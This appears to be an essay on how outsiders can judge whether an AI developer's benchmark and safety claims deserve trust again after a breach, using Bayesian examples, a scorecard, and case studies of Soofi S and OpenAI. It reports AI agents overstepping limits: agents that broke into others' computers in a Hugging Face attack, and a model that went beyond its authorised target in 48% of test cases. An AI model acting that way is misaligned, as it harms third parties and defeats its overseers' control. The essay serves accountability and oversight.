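A false benchmark score harms the customers who bought the model, as fraud does, but a false safety claim can harm people who never bought it, as pollution does. The break-in at Hugging Face did not result from its choice of AI supplier, and Australian Medicare patients had no contract with OpenAI to cancel. A programmer who subscribes to a model for writing code loses nothing when the same company's agents break into someone else's computers.

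Legal penalties may give developers only a weak incentive to be accurate. Suppose a false claim hides a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that would cost outsiders $10 billion, which is an expected harm of $10 million. California's maximum penalty for a false statement about catastrophic risk is $1 million per violation, so even a developer certain of paying it would bear only a tenth of that amount, unless the victims could also sue.

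Large customers might supply some of the missing pressure. *Corporate fraud and the value of reputations in the product market* (Johnson, Xie and Yi, 2014) tracked companies' sales to their large customers after the discovery of fraud. The customers' reactions raised the companies' selling costs and reduced their operating performance. The researchers attribute this to the damaged reputation rather than to other bad news that came out with the fraud. So customers can punish dishonesty towards others, perhaps because they expect similar treatment. A bank that catches a developer lying about its models' behaviour may well question the developer's promises to protect the bank's data.

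This reply applies best to outright lies and less well to carelessness or a withdrawn promise, which are weaker evidence of how the developer will treat its customers. It also depends on customers having an alternative. If only two or three developers offer a good enough model and all have broken safety promises, a customer may decide that leaving is pointless.

AI companies also depend on researchers who are hard to replace, some of whom care a great deal about safety. Losing them could hurt a developer more than losing a few customers. But many own shares, and they may think they can do more good by staying, so staff retention is only weak evidence that a developer can be trusted again. Confidentiality rules can also prevent those who leave from explaining why.

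Regulators can do more than either group if they have the power and use it. In the pollution research, Karpoff and colleagues found that companies lost more value when the legal penalties were larger. A regulator that could impose a serious fine for a false safety claim would give investors a reason to care about people they never deal with.

In *Reputation-Building Actions After Corporate Social Irresponsibility*, Cai, Raghunandan and colleagues classified 21,932 press releases from companies that had seriously broken environmental, labour or consumer safety laws. The companies took more reputation-building actions after they were exposed, but these actions typically did not benefit the people affected by the violation.

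A recovery in sales, share price or staffing is a poor guide to whether a developer's safety claims can be trusted again. The people at risk need evidence about the claims themselves.

### How many passed checks are enough

This example uses invented numbers to show how quickly such evidence should change an observer's mind. After a breach, the observer thinks there is a 30% chance that the developer reports carefully but made a mistake, and a 70% chance that it shades its results, regularly making them look a little better than they are. Outside checks confirm 95% of a careful developer's claims and 80% of a shading developer's.

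Many real checks are no stricter than the 80% figure implies. For example, Epoch AI compares reported science scores with its own results. Under the assumptions of its statistical test, a developer that reports its true score passes 95% of the time. If the standard error is 2.7 points, a developer that adds three points to its true score still passes about 80% of the time.

The odds that the developer is careful start at 3 to 7. By Bayes' rule, a passed check multiplies them by the ratio of the two probabilities, 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19.

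| Evidence | Probability if careful | Probability if shading | Effect on the odds | Confidence after it, starting at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes an outside check | 95% | 80% | × 1.19 | 34% |
| Fails an outside check | 5% | 20% | ÷ 4 | 10% |
| Volunteers a damaging result | 30% | 5% | × 6 | 72% |
| Apologises | 80% | 75% | × 1.07 | 31% |

To become 90% confident, the observer needs odds of 9 to 1, which are 21 times the starting odds. That takes 18 passed checks, since 17 multiply the odds by about 18.6 and 18 multiply them by about 22. One failure divides the odds by four, which cancels about eight passes.

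Volunteering a damaging result counts as much as passing about ten checks. It multiplies the odds by six, and eight passed checks are enough to supply the remaining factor of 3.5. An apology is very weak evidence because almost any developer would make one in this situation. The experiments on trust repair found that apologies can greatly change people's opinions, so people probably respond to them more than they should.

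Careful developers make mistakes too. One with a 95% pass rate has only a 40% chance of passing 18 checks in a row, so observers who demand a perfect record will reject many developers that deserve their trust. If occasional failures are allowed, a careful developer would need about 33 checks on average to bring the observer to 90% confidence. This standard protects observers fairly well against luck, since fewer than 1 in 20 shading developers would ever reach it, however many checks they took.

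The number of passes needed depends heavily on how strict the checks are. If a shading developer passed only 60% of them, the observer would need seven passes instead of 18. If it passed 90%, the observer would need 57. Epoch AI's test would reach about the 60% rate with a little over twice as many questions. Stricter checks can therefore shorten the wait by years. An observer who counts passes without considering how likely the checks were to catch shading will be much too confident.

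#### Checks that the developer selects

Checks are weaker evidence if the developer chooses which claims to submit. A developer that shades its claims knows which of its figures are sound and will submit those. Suppose this raises its pass rate from 80% to 94%, while a careful developer still passes 95% of the time. Each pass then multiplies the odds that the developer is careful by only 1.01, and the observer would need 288 passes. Having an outsider pick the figures at random, after the developer has published them, avoids this problem.

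The calculation also treats the checks as independent. If the same team produced 18 figures for one launch with the same software, the figures may all be right or wrong together. An outsider who reruns and confirms all 18 therefore has much weaker evidence than one who confirms three figures from each of six launches.

Another assumption is that the developer doesn't change. A careful developer may start slanting its results when it falls behind a rival or when a new head of research arrives. Earlier passes should count for less after such a change, and checks should continue after the observer reaches 90%.

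#### What makes a volunteered result damaging

A developer that has read this calculation could try to gain trust by volunteering harmless bad news. But the sixfold increase applies only to a result that outsiders were unlikely to find on their own and that a developer that shades its results would badly want to hide, for example because it loses the developer a sale or removes its lead over a rival.

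OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) earns the company some credit by this standard, because it reported that OpenAI's own model had seen some of the benchmark's problems. But so had the models it tested from Anthropic and Google, so the disclosure did not put OpenAI at a disadvantage, and a developer that slants its reports in its own favor might have published it too.

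#### When 90% is not enough

The 90% standard is arbitrary. Customers care most about whether the developer's next claim will hold up. If a customer is 30% confident that the developer is the type whose claims pass a check 95% of the time, rather than the type whose claims pass 80% of the time, the next claim has an 84.5% chance of passing (0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 80%). At 90% confidence, the chance is 93.5%.

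Someone choosing a tool for drafting emails can accept an 84.5% chance that a claim is true, without waiting for any checks. But if a false claim would lose a customer 20 times what a true one would gain, the customer should rely on the claim only when it is more than 95% likely to be true. In this example, no number of passed checks on the developer's other claims can raise the likelihood above 95%, because even a careful developer is wrong 5% of the time. The customer should have the claim itself checked before relying on it, however much it trusts the developer.

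### A scorecard for customers, regulators and journalists

Most people can't estimate these probabilities, but they can look for the kinds of evidence that should change the estimates most. The scorecard below counts time from the day the breach becomes public. One month is long enough to correct the record, and six months should be long enough for a full investigation and some internal changes. Over two years, a developer that launches a model every four months has six chances to publish accurate claims, and outsiders who rerun three randomly chosen figures from each launch will have made 18 checks.

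| | After one month | After six months | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Customer** | A dated notice withdraws the false claim, and the developer has sent it to everyone it knows relied on the claim | The developer has rechecked its other current claims, and the customer's own tests agree with the ones it depends on | Outsiders have confirmed about 18 randomly chosen figures from several launches, plus about eight more for each failure |
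| **Regulator** | The developer has kept the test records and approval messages, warned anyone it may have harmed, and named an investigator | The investigator has reported what staff knew, and someone outside the launch team approves new claims | Outside evaluators still have access, have published something unwelcome, and can show what the developer did about it |
| **Journalist** | Archived copies of the page match the developer's account of what it changed and when | The developer has met the dates it promised, and employees who raised objections still work there | Most of the bad news about the developer's claims came from the developer before anyone else exposed it |

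A developer's benchmark scores, safety claims and promises need to be judged separately, because it can report its mathematics results accurately and still hide a dangerous incident. A developer that has withdrawn a promise, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause, can provide evidence that its promises are trustworthy again by keeping a new one when breaking it would have been profitable. Chances to do this are rarer than benchmark launches, so trust in a developer's promises will usually take longer to rebuild than trust in its figures.

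Some events should lower trust again, even after a long run of good results:

- An outside check fails and the error flattered the model. An error that made the model look worse is evidence of carelessness but not of shading.
- The developer changes a published figure without saying so, or its records contradict an explanation it gave earlier.
- The developer reduces an evaluator's access, or replaces the evaluator, soon after an unfavourable finding.
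- An injured party learns of an incident from someone else, or long after the developer knew.
- The same fault happens again. *How Do Environmental Violation Events Harm Corporate Reputation?* found that the media consider companies with earlier violations more culpable for a new one and that their reputations suffer more. This is a reasonable reaction, since a second identical fault suggests that the repair after the first did not work.

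A donation, a famous new executive or a rise in sales should not change the score in either direction.

### Soofi S and OpenAI on the scorecard

By early December 2026, about five months had passed since the contamination incident involving the German team behind Soofi S, and three months since the changing figures on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra page. The scorecard can show how well each began rebuilding trust, but not yet whether either has earned it back.

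The Soofi S team did nearly everything the scorecard calls for in the first month. Droste and colleagues even disclosed that questions had leaked from three benchmarks for which they had never published a score.

That disclosure is the kind of evidence that should count most, although the team gave up little by making it because it had no scores to withdraw. If a team that shades its results would be half as likely as a careful one to make the disclosure, it doubles the odds that the team is careful and raises an observer's confidence from 30% to 46%. The observer might reasonably start above 30%, because the labelling mistake has an innocent explanation that outsiders can verify in the published data.

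The team has no track record yet. Its next model will be the first real test of its new checks, and outsiders can look for reworded and translated test questions, which the team's own overlap search could miss. If they find more, the team will have repeated the same fault, and a second well-written notice should not protect its score.

OpenAI's handling of its benchmark figures fell short of the standard for the first month. It changed the figures without listing the changes on the launch page, and it gave Forlini no separate reason for the swing in the hallucination rate. The change log in its system card shows that it can document revisions properly. Journalists can check whether it has improved since by comparing archived copies of each later launch page.

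OpenAI's safety disclosures need a separate score, and the evidence on them is mixed. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. A developer that shades the truth would normally avoid this, but after the Hugging Face attack, reporters and lawmakers were already looking for such cases. If a careful developer had a 30% chance of publishing them and a shading one 15%, the disclosures double the odds that OpenAI is being careful, instead of multiplying them by six. The embedded assessors, who arrived in November, are another good sign, and their work will be stronger evidence if they publish something OpenAI would have preferred to keep quiet.

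Other evidence weighs against restoring trust. The Australian government did not learn of a June breach until September, and OpenAI has not answered the main factual questions about its dismissal of three safety researchers. If an independent reviewer found that OpenAI had punished the researchers for talking to evaluators, that should count as heavily as a failed check, because the other evidence depends on staff being free to talk.

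One of OpenAI's claims would make a particularly good test. The company reports on the Astra launch page that, after the Hugging Face attack, it built an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards used in the released product, and Astra in none. If the evaluation had 100 cases, a result of zero would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which would be serious for agents that run thousands of tasks a day.

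The claim concerns harm to people who aren't OpenAI's customers, so customers have little reason to test it. An assessor could write new scenarios, keep them secret from OpenAI until the test, and publish how often the model failed. If OpenAI allows this and the results support its figure, people outside its customer base will have their first independent reason to believe that figure.
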